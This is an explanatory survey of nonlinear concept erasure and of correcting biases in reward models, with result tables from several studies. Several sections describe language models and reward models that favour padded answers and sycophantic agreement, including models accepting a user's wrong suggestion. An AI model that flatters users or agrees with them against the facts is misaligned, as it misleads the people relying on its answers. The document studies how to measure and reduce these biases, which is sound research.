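| OSCaR | One direction captures each concept, and the two should be unrelated | Two word lists | All information about the bias |
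| CARE | The target has a distinctive part outside the anchors | Names of the target and anchors | Whatever the target shares with the anchors |
| R-ClArC | The condition identifies the affected inputs | Z, and the associated classes if the condition uses them | Bias in missed inputs; which inputs it corrected |

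## Do nonlinear erasers avoid the trade-off?

Rebalancing, contrastive pairs and JSE protect the task by leaving Z predictable through W. Nonlinear erasers instead try to prevent any classifier, including a neural network, from predicting Z. Several recent ones lose much less task accuracy than their predecessors, so part of the trade-off may have been a weakness of the older methods.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

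Linear erasers equalise only the groups' means, so a nonlinear probe can still tell the groups apart by their spread or shape. Real representations contain a lot of this signal. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, applied LEACE to BERT representations of the Bias in Bios biographies and then trained a small neural network to predict gender. The network was 98.6% accurate, compared with 99.4% before erasure. Accuracy at predicting profession also fell only slightly, from 80.0% to 79.8%. LEACE deletes one direction out of 768, and a nonlinear probe can reconstruct most of the lost information from the others.

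Hiding gender from a nonlinear network reduces task accuracy more, for two reasons. The eraser has to change many more directions, and any of them may carry task information. Also, if X′ is fully independent of gender, so is every function of X′, which means a nonlinear network can no longer avoid the accuracy limits that follow from demographic parity.

### Density matching

Saillenfest and Lemberger developed a method that makes this trade-off visible. It trains an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number of directions and makes the two groups' distributions match. The training loss is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of pairs within each group with the average similarity of pairs across groups. If similarity is a Gaussian function of distance, the discrepancy is zero only when the distributions are identical.

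Matching whole distributions this way left some of the strong linear signal in place, so the better version first applies a form of LEACE. The results below are for that version on Bias in Bios, where always guessing the most common label gives 53.5% accuracy for gender and 33.5% for profession.

| Directions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no erasure) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
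| 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Removing the last few points of gender accuracy reduces profession accuracy the most. Cutting the representation from 150 directions to 50 lowers gender accuracy by 1.8 points and profession accuracy by 11.4. Some of this loss occurs because projections can only delete whole directions. When a bias is spread thinly over hundreds of directions, removing it means deleting most of the representation.

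### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, replace the projection with a series of small neural networks. Their eraser, Obliviator, minimises the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). This measure extends covariance to nonlinear relations by considering all smooth functions f of the representation and g of the bias label, and adding up the squared covariances between f(X′) and g(Z) over a set of matched pairs of functions. For n examples, the estimate is

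HSIC = trace(K H L H) / n².

K contains the similarity between the representations of each pair of examples, L contains the similarity between their bias labels, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large when examples with similar representations tend to share a bias label. With suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, the exact value is zero only if X′ and Z are independent.

Obliviator repeats two steps:

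1. **Hide the bias.** It trains a network with one hidden layer to lower the HSIC between its output and Z. The loss also rewards a high HSIC between the output and the original representation, the current input and, if available, the task label W.
2. **Bring out the rest.** It looks for functions of the network's output that covary strongly with the quantities to preserve and have zero covariance with every function of Z in the chosen family. These functions become the coordinates of the next input.

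The second step matters because the first step's two goals conflict, and training tends to lose weak task signals. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without the second step, gender accuracy fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated above chance.

The Obliviator paper plots task accuracy against bias accuracy throughout erasure, with and without task labels. Obliviator reduced bias accuracy to chance on all three datasets, while the best earlier method stopped 8 to 14 points above chance. Task labels helped most when the task had only two classes. With them, Obliviator hid the race associated with a tweet's dialect and lost almost no accuracy at detecting whether the tweet mentioned another user. On Bias in Bios, the labels made less difference at first, probably because the 28 professions account for so much of the original representation that preserving it also preserves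 them. The labels helped more towards the end, when the remaining gender information was harder to separate from profession.

The experiment with skewed tweets, mentioned earlier, shows most clearly how much correlation reduces task accuracy after nonlinear erasure. The table shows sentiment accuracy after Obliviator, without task labels, reduced race accuracy to each of three levels. The values of β assume equal numbers of happy and sad tweets.

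| Happy tweets in African-American English | β | Before erasure | Race at 75% | Race at 65% | Race at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

With uncorrelated labels, nearly complete erasure lowers accuracy by less than 1 point. At β = 0.6, it lowers accuracy by 14.6 points. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. That explains why such an eraser would do badly on balanced data. But on data with the same skew, even a perfect estimate would not prevent some loss, because predictions independent of race could be at most 70% accurate at β = 0.6.

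Obliviator also did better on representations from more capable language models. On those from DeepSeek, a model with 7 billion parameters, the Obliviator paper reports only a mild loss of profession accuracy when task labels were used. It concludes that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and is not necessarily inherent in the world. This is partly right, since erasure is easier when a model encodes gender and profession more separately. But a better language model doesn't change the share of women in each profession, which is a property of the dataset.

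### Preserving information by reconstruction

Like Obliviator, the autoencoder in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses HSIC to hide Z. To preserve everything else, Obliviator rewards a high HSIC with the original representation, while the autoencoder has to reconstruct that representation from X′ and Z. The autoencoder's guarantee assumes that the content is independent of the bias.

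Simai and colleagues argue that a high HSIC is a poor measure of preserved information. With a fixed kernel, multiplying a representation by a tiny constant moves its HSIC with any variable towards zero, even though this removes no information. Obliviator normalises its outputs to prevent this, but its objective still depends on the kernel and can favour information to which the kernel is more sensitive.

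The methods were compared on Bias in Bios, using the same probes for each. Always guessing "male" would be 53.7% accurate. Each method is compared at roughly the gender accuracy shown in the second column.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% without task labels, 61% with them |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
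| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

On BERT, the autoencoder keeps 18 points more task accuracy than Obliviator without task labels and 13 points more than Obliviator with them, although the autoencoder never uses those labels. These differences are large enough to show that much of Obliviator's accuracy loss was avoidable. The LLaMA row looks best partly because its gender accuracy remains more than 9 points above the majority rate.

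The autoencoder still has the trade-off, since more passes through the BERT data lowered profession accuracy along with gender accuracy. Profession accuracy was about 80.5% before erasure. After 200 passes, it was 76.3% and gender accuracy was 60.4%. After 500 passes, profession accuracy was 72.3% and gender accuracy was 54.7%.

Simai and colleagues also tried other probes on Bias in Bios. A support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 54.3% and 56.8% for gender, so the result doesn't depend on one type of probe. On each of the two tweet datasets, they tested independence from race directly, using 20 separate samples of 1,000 tweets and 20 of 5,000. They used a 5% significance level, at which about one false alarm in 20 is normal. The test never detected a dependence in the smaller samples, but it did in 13 of the larger samples for one dataset and 10 for the other, so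 a weak dependence remains.

### MANCE

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, in *MANCE*, start from the idea that the representations of natural inputs occupy only a small, curved region of the available space, called a manifold. An edit that pushes a representation out of this region may corrupt information about many other concepts. Their method therefore restricts each edit to directions in which similar natural representations vary:

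1. Find the unedited representations nearest to the current one, and compute the main directions in which they differ from each other.
2. Train a neural probe for Z and compute its gradient, the direction in which a small change alters the probe's output the most. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the local directions, with more weight on those that vary more.
3. Shrink the representation along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

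The method runs for 60 rounds and retrains the probe every eight. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the spread of the two groups differs most.

Avitan and colleagues measured how much erasure damaged control concepts, which the eraser should preserve. They set a limit on how far control accuracy could fall. Among the rounds within that limit, they reported the one that brought the bias probe closest to chance. In the CelebA test described earlier, the controls are the five attributes least or most correlated with the erased one. The table shows how many of the 40 attributes each method brought to within half a point of chance without exceeding the limit.

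| Allowed fall in control accuracy | MANCE++, least correlated | MANCE++, most correlated | Obliviator, least correlated | Obliviator, most correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 35 | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 points | 39 | 28 | 29 | 15 |
| 5 points | 40 | 33 | 37 | 30 |
| 10 points | 40 | 36 | 38 | 34 |

With the smallest budget, correlated controls reduce the number of successes by more than half for MANCE++ and from 15 to 2 for Obliviator. MANCE++ does better in both conditions. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because the erased attribute itself helps predict these controls.

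The counts are also noisy. Each test used 300 photographs, so half a point is one or two pictures.

On text, Avitan and colleagues erased three concepts from 13 language models: gender, the safety of an answer, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The table gives the average accuracy of a neural probe for each concept, with a budget of 5 points for MANCE++.

| Erased concept | Control | Majority guess | After LEACE | After both preparatory steps | After MANCE++ | Change in control accuracy |
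|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Profession | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% | −1.4 points |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% | 0.0 points |
| Sycophancy | Preferred answer | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% | −0.4 points |

For sycophancy, the two preparatory steps alone achieved nearly all of the erasure. Gender was the hardest to erase with only a small loss of accuracy. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance on only 3 of the 13 models when profession accuracy could fall by up to 1 point, and on 12 when it could fall by up to 5. Obliviator did not do so on any model at either limit.

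To test the restriction, Avitan and colleagues ran a version that followed the full gradient. It left the probe 6 to 10 points above chance on average and often exceeded the budget. That version also used one step size for all examples instead of limiting each example's step, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of better directions from that of smaller, better-adapted steps.

### Different tests of chance

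A gender accuracy near chance means different things in these papers, because they use different probes and select their results differently.

| Paper | Probe for the bias | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Saillenfest and Lemberger | Small neural network with standard settings | Average of five runs |
| Akbari and colleagues | Best of three neural networks and seven support vector machines | The whole curve, using the worst run |
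| Simai and colleagues | Best of three neural networks with five hidden layers | The best of five training runs |
| Avitan and colleagues | Small neural network, trained for 200 steps | The round closest to chance within the budget, chosen on the test data |

The choice of probe can change whether erasure appears to have worked. In one of Akbari and colleagues' experiments, neural networks could not predict gender after erasure, but a support vector machine predicted it with about 80% accuracy. The networks did equally well once the researchers had reduced the number of dimensions, so the information had survived erasure in a form that was hard to learn.

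The MANCE results show signs of a similar problem. After LEACE alone, Avitan and colleagues' probe predicted gender with 74.3% accuracy on average, and no better than chance on one model, Gemma-3-12B. Saillenfest and Lemberger's probe reached 98.6% after the same eraser. The two studies used different language models, but Avitan and colleagues also used much less training data, about 7,000 biographies compared with 260,000. The MANCE paper's comparisons between erasers are still informative, but its claims to have reduced probe accuracy to chance are weaker evidence.

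The gender result is also surprising because profession predicts gender. Before erasure, Saillenfest and Lemberger's profession classifier assigned men and women to the 28 professions at rates that differed by 0.57 in total, which is a total variation distance of about 0.29. Someone could guess gender from its predictions alone with at least 61% accuracy. To make these predictions independent of gender, an eraser has to change at least 13% of them. The classifier may have been unsure about many of those, so accuracy could fall by less than 13 points, but an average loss of only 1.4 points would be remarkable, and a weak gender probe is the more likely explanation.

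### Avoidable and unavoidable losses

Even an ideal probe can score only slightly above the majority rate when the leak is meaningful. On BERT, the autoencoder's probe accuracy is 56%, and 53.7% of the biographies describe men. Because the groups are unequal, this accuracy is compatible with a total variation distance of up to 0.18 between them. At that distance, an eraser has to change at least 5% of profession predictions, compared with 13% for complete erasure. Allowing a leak of about 2 points can therefore avoid most of the required changes, which helps to explain why the last few points of erasure reduce task performance so much in every method that reports them.

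Results that look like complete erasure can also come from hiding Z mainly within the task classes. Akbari and colleagues measured two kinds of gender gap on Bias in Bios with BERT, each combined over the 28 professions:

| Gap between men and women | Before erasure | After Obliviator |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rates, within professions | 0.157 | 0.046 |
| Rates of predicting each profession | 0.0204 | 0.0147 |

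The gap within professions fell by 71%, but the overall gap fell by only 28%. If the representation had been independent of gender, the overall gap would have been zero apart from sampling error. The overall gap looks small because it is an average over 28 professions. Summed over those professions, the differences come to 0.41, enough to correctly guess the gender of 60% of people in a balanced sample from the predicted profession alone. Akbari and colleagues illustrate their method with a plot in which men and women overlap within each profession while the professions stay separate. A representation that fully matched this plot would still reveal gender through profession.

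More powerful erasers cannot remove the conflict between hiding Z overall and hiding it within each task class. The conflict comes from the labels and, as shown earlier, applies to nonlinear scores too. If a nonlinear eraser makes the representation nearly independent of Z and keeps most of the task information, an audit should look for the bias among people with the same profession.

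## Does projection work on reward models?

A reward model is a frozen reader whose task label W is the quality of an answer. Language models are trained on its scores, so they can learn its bias.

### How the bias reaches the language model

During training, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. If k is the weight of this penalty, the best trained model gives an answer y a probability proportional to

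π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / k),

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and R(y) is its reward. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the longer one gets 0.1 more reward. With k = 0.02, a value from one of the experiments in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the longer answer ends up about 148 times as likely. Real training stops well before this optimum, but the exponential explains why a small bias can have a large effect.

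*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by training two small language models with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words on average, and their score for unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74. Their quality hardly changed, going from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. For Llama-3.2-3B, the score for sycophancy rose from 0.06 to 0.11.

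However, the reward should not ignore length, confidence and agreement altogether. A longer answer may contain more information, a confident tone is appropriate when the answer is probably right, and agreeing with users is sensible if they are often right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and users suggest the correct one 70% of the time. An answer that agrees with the user is then correct with probability 0.7 and one that disagrees with probability 0.3, so the association strength β between agreement and correctness is 0.4.

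Fein and colleagues therefore want length to make no difference to the reward among equally correct answers, which is the within-class goal. They don't aim for a reward that is unrelated to length across all answers.

### Projecting the last hidden state

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B share a training pipeline but start from different language models. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and DeBERTa is an older and much weaker model.

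The representation X is the last layer's output at the final token of the answer, which the reward head turns into a score. For each bias, the researchers built contrastive pairs, such as a concise and a padded solution to the same problem, so that differences between questions would not enter the direction. They then took the difference of means, as in mean projection. With p as this direction, scaled to length 1, the correction is

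x′ = x − α(p·x)p.

The strength α sets how much of the direction to remove. Setting α = 1 gives an ordinary projection, and α = 0.5 removes half of the direction. Fein and colleagues used α = 1 everywhere except in one experiment on confidence. To remove several biases at once, they first made the biases' directions orthogonal.

Most reward heads are linear, so that R = w·x + b. The corrected reward is then

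R′ = R − α(w·p)(p·x).

In the pairs used for fitting, the correction multiplies the average reward gap between the two versions by 1 − α. At α = 1 the average gap is zero, and at α = 1.5 it has the opposite sign and half its original size.

The formula also shows that the correction can do harm by removing information about quality. Good pairs keep quality differences out of the estimate of p, but answers of different quality may still have different values of p·x, and the correction removes those differences along with the bias.

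### Length on mathematics questions

The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one on the mathematics questions described at the start. The incorrect answer was about as long as the concise correct one.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Padded, before | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
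| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

Before projection, the four newer models were between 7.5 and 25 points less accurate when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had evidently gone too far in curating against long answers. Projection closed about three quarters of this gap in three of the models and barely changed their accuracy on concise answers. It also removed DeBERTa's apparent skill with padded answers, because DeBERTa had been rewarding length and could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

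In Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap shrank only from 7.5 to 5.5 points. Projection removes the average reward gap in the fitting pairs, so the remaining 5.5 points must have another cause. The direction may transfer imperfectly to new questions, or a correct solution may be harder to recognise when it is almost three times as long, in which case part of the remaining gap is not a length bias.

### Length on other questions

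Fein and colleagues also applied the direction from the mathematics questions to RewardBench2, a benchmark that covers safety, reasoning and chat. They fitted new directions for best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, and GSM8K, a mathematics dataset. The table shows the correlation between reward and length before and after projection. The last two columns compare only answers to the same prompt.

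| Reward model | RewardBench2 | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 → 0.067 | 0.168 → 0.005 | 0.297 → −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 → 0.496 | 0.088 → 0.041 | −0.024 → −0.013 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 → 0.305 | 0.065 → 0.032 | −0.005 → −0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 → 0.441 | −0.061 → −0.011 | 0.030 → 0.001 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 → 0.305 | 0.134 → 0.087 | 0.022 → −0.007 |

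On RewardBench2, the four newer models already gave higher rewards to longer answers, and the correction strengthened this tendency, significantly so in AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues regard the increase as intended because these models penalise padding, but that penalty appeared on mathematics questions. Rewarding length even more on RewardBench2 could be a mistake. We can't tell from the correlation alone, because longer answers may be better there.

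The best-of-N results measure quality more directly. For AlpacaEval, the table shows how often the corrected model's choice beat the original model's, after adjusting for length. For GSM8K, it shows the share of chosen answers that were correct.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 54.4% | 32.8% | 36.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.8% | 65.8% | 65.7% |
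| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 46.2% | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.5% |

Average GSM8K accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. On AlpacaEval, the three Skywork models improved slightly and AllenAI-Llama-8B became clearly worse, although its correlation with length moved closer to zero. Fein and colleagues fitted the AlpacaEval directions by comparing the two longest with the two shortest of the 64 answers to each prompt. Such answers can differ in quality as well as length, which is one possible reason AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse.

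Fein and colleagues compared projection with an earlier method that estimates the effect of length on the score and subtracts it. The earlier method cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all AlpacaEval answers, but raised it from 0.103 to 0.116 among answers to the same prompt. The pooled figure is misleading because best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt.

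### Is a 5-point margin strict enough?

To check for side effects, Fein and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench2, where a model has to give its highest score to the right answer. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after they projected out length. The last column of the table combines the corrections for length, position, hedging and stated confidence.

| Reward model | Original | Length | Hedging | All four |
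|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% | 68.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 77.9% | 79.6% | 77.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 89.5% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

They then ran a non-inferiority test to check whether the data ruled out a loss larger than a chosen margin. Every correction passed with a margin of 5 percentage points, which they chose because the five best models on the benchmark's leaderboard were about 5 points apart.

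The leaderboard is a reason for a smaller margin than this one. A non-inferiority margin should be a loss too small to matter, and a loss of 4.9 points could move the best reward model to about fifth place. With a margin of 1 point, the length correction would fail in AllenAI-Llama-8B, which lost 1.9 points. DeBERTa's result is weak evidence either way, because most questions offer four answers and its score was close to chance from the start.

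The measured losses are better evidence than the test. The length correction lowered the three Skywork models' scores by at most 0.8 points, so it did little harm to their rankings on this benchmark.

But training uses the size of reward gaps as well as rankings. In one Skywork model, projecting out hedging reduced the average reward gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 to 5.2. Dividing every reward by four preserves all rankings but has the same effect on training as quadrupling the penalty weight k. Unless the training algorithm rescales rewards, a language model would learn much less from the corrected model, and accuracy on RewardBench2 would not show this.

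*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a more general limit, that benchmark results can't always show whether a correction will improve the trained model's answers. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each with variance 1, and a correction removes the length term. On the benchmark, the three are uncorrelated. In the language model's own answers, length and quality have correlation ρ, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. If the values are normally distributed, the correction changes the quality of the trained model's answers by −ρ/k. It lowers quality if longer answers tend to be better (ρ > 0), because rewarding length had also been raising quality, and raises quality if longer answers tend to be worse. The benchmark results are identical in both cases, even if the benchmark measures quality perfectly. Developers therefore need to test a correction on answers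 from the language model they plan to train.

Liu and colleagues trained language models with a corrected reward, which Fein and colleagues did not do. Their edit to the reward head has the same form as the projection above, but uses different directions and separately chosen strengths. After this training, Qwen3-4B wrote 285 words on average instead of 331, and its quality score was 4.53 instead of 4.29. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 291 words instead of 318 at nearly the same quality. These results are encouraging for edits of this kind, but they come from one reward model and one judge.

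### Confidence

Confidence is the clearest case of a bias mixed with a useful signal. Fein and colleagues first studied hedging, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good reward model should prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged correct one, and prefer either to an incorrect answer. Among incorrect answers, it should prefer the hedged ones.

All five models penalised hedging too heavily. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when the correct answer contained the hedge. Projection reduced this drop to at most 1.8 points in every model, and two models were slightly more accurate when the correct answer was hedged than when it was direct.

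The next table shows how often Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the reward model gets right | 99.7% | 65.4% |
| Questions the reward model gets wrong | 98.6% | 33.7% |

Before projection, the preference for directness was almost the same whether or not the model could answer the question, but afterwards it depended strongly on whether the model could. The other models and datasets show a similar pattern, with few exceptions. However, the first row should have stayed near 100%, because hedging shouldn't raise an answer's score when the model can identify the answer as correct. Projection removed some justified preference for directness along with the bias.

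The hedging correction also worked as intended on RewardBench2, shifting preferences toward answers that expressed more uncertainty. Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases where the correction changed which answer a model preferred, and asked GPT-5.1 to rate the uncertainty in both answers from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones.

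In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues recorded whether the reward model ranked the correct answer to each question first. They then added an explicit label, "confidence: low", "medium" or "high", to the correct answer and recorded which version scored highest. They measured calibration as the rank correlation between these two results. A well-calibrated model would give the "high" version the highest score only on questions where it ranked the correct answer first.

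| Reward model | Original | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full projection doubled calibration in Skywork-Qwen-8B, making it the best-calibrated model. In Skywork-Llama-8B, full projection cut calibration by more than half, while half strength preserved it. AllenAI-Llama-8B improved at half strength but got much worse at full strength.

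Fein and colleagues attribute the difference to what the direction encodes. A strongly biased model prefers "high" on almost every answer, so the direction mostly captures this fixed preference, and deleting it reveals the differences between questions. In a model that already prefers "high" mainly where it is justified, the direction also encodes the model's real confidence. The results fit this explanation, since the two models with the best original calibration lost the most at α = 1.

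The collapse at α = 1.5 fits the formula for the average gap. A model that used to favour "high" regardless of the question now tends to favour "low", and this fixed preference again hides the differences between questions.

No single projection strength suits all five models. Choosing a strength requires questions with known answers, which should be separate from those used to report the result. A developer who applied full projection to every model, as Fein and colleagues did for the other biases, would damage two of the four newer models.

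### Agreement with the user

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is 12". On questions that the reward models could answer without help, a wrong suggestion made them prefer the wrong answer in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases.

They fitted a direction to separate answers that agreed with the suggestion from answers that disagreed, and projected it out. The table averages their results over four datasets. Wrongful agreement means a wrong suggestion led the model to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have answered correctly. Helpful agreement means a correct suggestion led the model to the correct answer when it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

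| Reward model | Wrongful, before | Wrongful, after | Helpful, before | Helpful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

Wrongful agreement fell by 2 to 11 points and helpful agreement by 13 to 54. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, wrongful agreement never fell without helpful agreement also falling. The worst result was for AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics, where wrongful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

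Some loss of helpful agreement was inevitable. A correction that removed all influence of the suggestion would reduce both rates to zero, because the model would keep its original answer. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often users are right when the model is wrong. Projection failed because it removed much of the suggestion's helpful influence and left most of its harmful influence.

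Part of the problem is that the direction separates agreement from disagreement, so a rightful and a wrongful agreement can have the same value of p·x and lose the same amount of reward. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found a similar effect in a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Buchan subtracted the model's average representation when it agreed from its average when it disagreed, and added the result to push the model towards disagreement. He then presented the model with both sides of each topic. On topics where it had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better, agreement fell by 89%. But agreement with facts, such as the Earth being round, also fell, by 14%. The model represented the two kinds of agreement in largely separate subspaces, but the direction overlapped equally with both.

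A direction fitted to wrongful agreement might do better. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) fitted separate directions for wrongful and rightful agreement in several language models. In Qwen3-30B, the two were almost identical in the early layers (a cosine of about 0.99) and almost perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07), then partly realigned from layer 30. Adding either direction in the middle layers could change the corresponding kind of agreement and leave the other nearly unchanged.

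Fein and colleagues edited only the last layer, where the two kinds of agreement may be hard to separate again. Editing a middle layer could work better, but the evidence for this comes from language models answering simple arithmetic and factual questions, and reward models may not separate the two in the same way. Editing a middle layer also carries the same risk of distortion as it does with SPLINCE.

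### Low-complexity and high-complexity biases

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position biases low-complexity because removing a linear direction reduces them. They call sycophancy and a preference for particular writing styles high-complexity because these depend on context and are hard to correct this way.

If biases are divided only by whether projection worked on them, the division can't explain why it worked. Fein and colleagues therefore looked for independent evidence by running one round of INLP on the last layer. A low-complexity bias should be easy to detect before that round and hard to detect after it. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five reward models.

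| Bias | First probe | After one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Position | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Style | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |

Sycophancy looks different, but the comparison with length is uneven. The length probe had to tell long answers from short ones, whereas the sycophancy probe had to tell wrongful agreement from rightful agreement, even though the correction removed the distinction between agreement and disagreement. A matching test for length would check whether a probe can tell padding from useful detail, and length might then look complex too. On another dataset, the mostly linear first steps of MANCE nearly erased sycophancy, which also suggests that it isn't inherently nonlinear.

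Style doesn't fit the division either. One deletion removed most of the style signal, as it did for position. Fein and colleagues report no attempt to project style out of a reward model, so its classification as a resistant bias is based on argument rather than experiment. The bias itself is also uncertain. They measured how typical each answer was of one language model compared with nine others, and found that this correlated with reward at about 0.1 on average and 0.37 at most. The analysis did not control for quality, so answers typical of a better language model may have received higher rewards because they were better.

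The INLP test also does not predict where projection works. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, one deletion reduced the AUROC for position from 0.89 to 0.51, but projection barely reduced the model's position bias on multiple-choice mathematics questions. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions fell from 17.2 to 16.0 points. Skywork-Llama-8B had less length information left after one deletion than Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (0.59 against 0.77), but projection closed much less of its length gap. The effect of projection depends on w·p, the weight that the reward head gives to the direction, and a probe does not measure this weight because it only measures what X encodes.

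The division therefore describes the results more than it explains them. Fein and colleagues offer a better explanation when they write that agreement lies along the same direction as useful signals. This explanation is based on overlap with quality rather than complexity, so it applies equally to confidence, a supposedly simple bias whose removal damaged calibration in two models. Developers can test it before they edit anything by measuring, on ordinary answers of known quality, how much p·x adds to the rest of the representation in predicting which answers are correct. The more it adds, the more damage full projection should do.

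## What else can be done when a reward model's bias is entangled with quality?

Deleting one direction from a reward model's last layer corrected much of the length bias on mathematics questions, but it also removed most of the benefit of a user's correct suggestions. Other methods correct the score, suppress selected parts of the network or change the training, but each still needs some way to distinguish bias from quality.

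*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) helps compare them because it varies correctness and style separately. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the same style as the incorrect answer in normal pairs, and the less elaborate style in hard pairs.

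A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. The gap between easy and hard accuracy therefore measures reliance on style, and normal accuracy measures how well the model judges content. The correction removes a cue that helped on the easy comparisons, so a fall in easy accuracy doesn't by itself mean the model has become worse. If hard accuracy exceeds easy accuracy, the correction has gone too far.

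### Subtracting the effect of length from the score

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) uses only scores and lengths. For each answer, it fits a regression line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight, and then subtracts the score the line predicts. The method assumes that the bias changes slowly with length and that average quality doesn't change with length.

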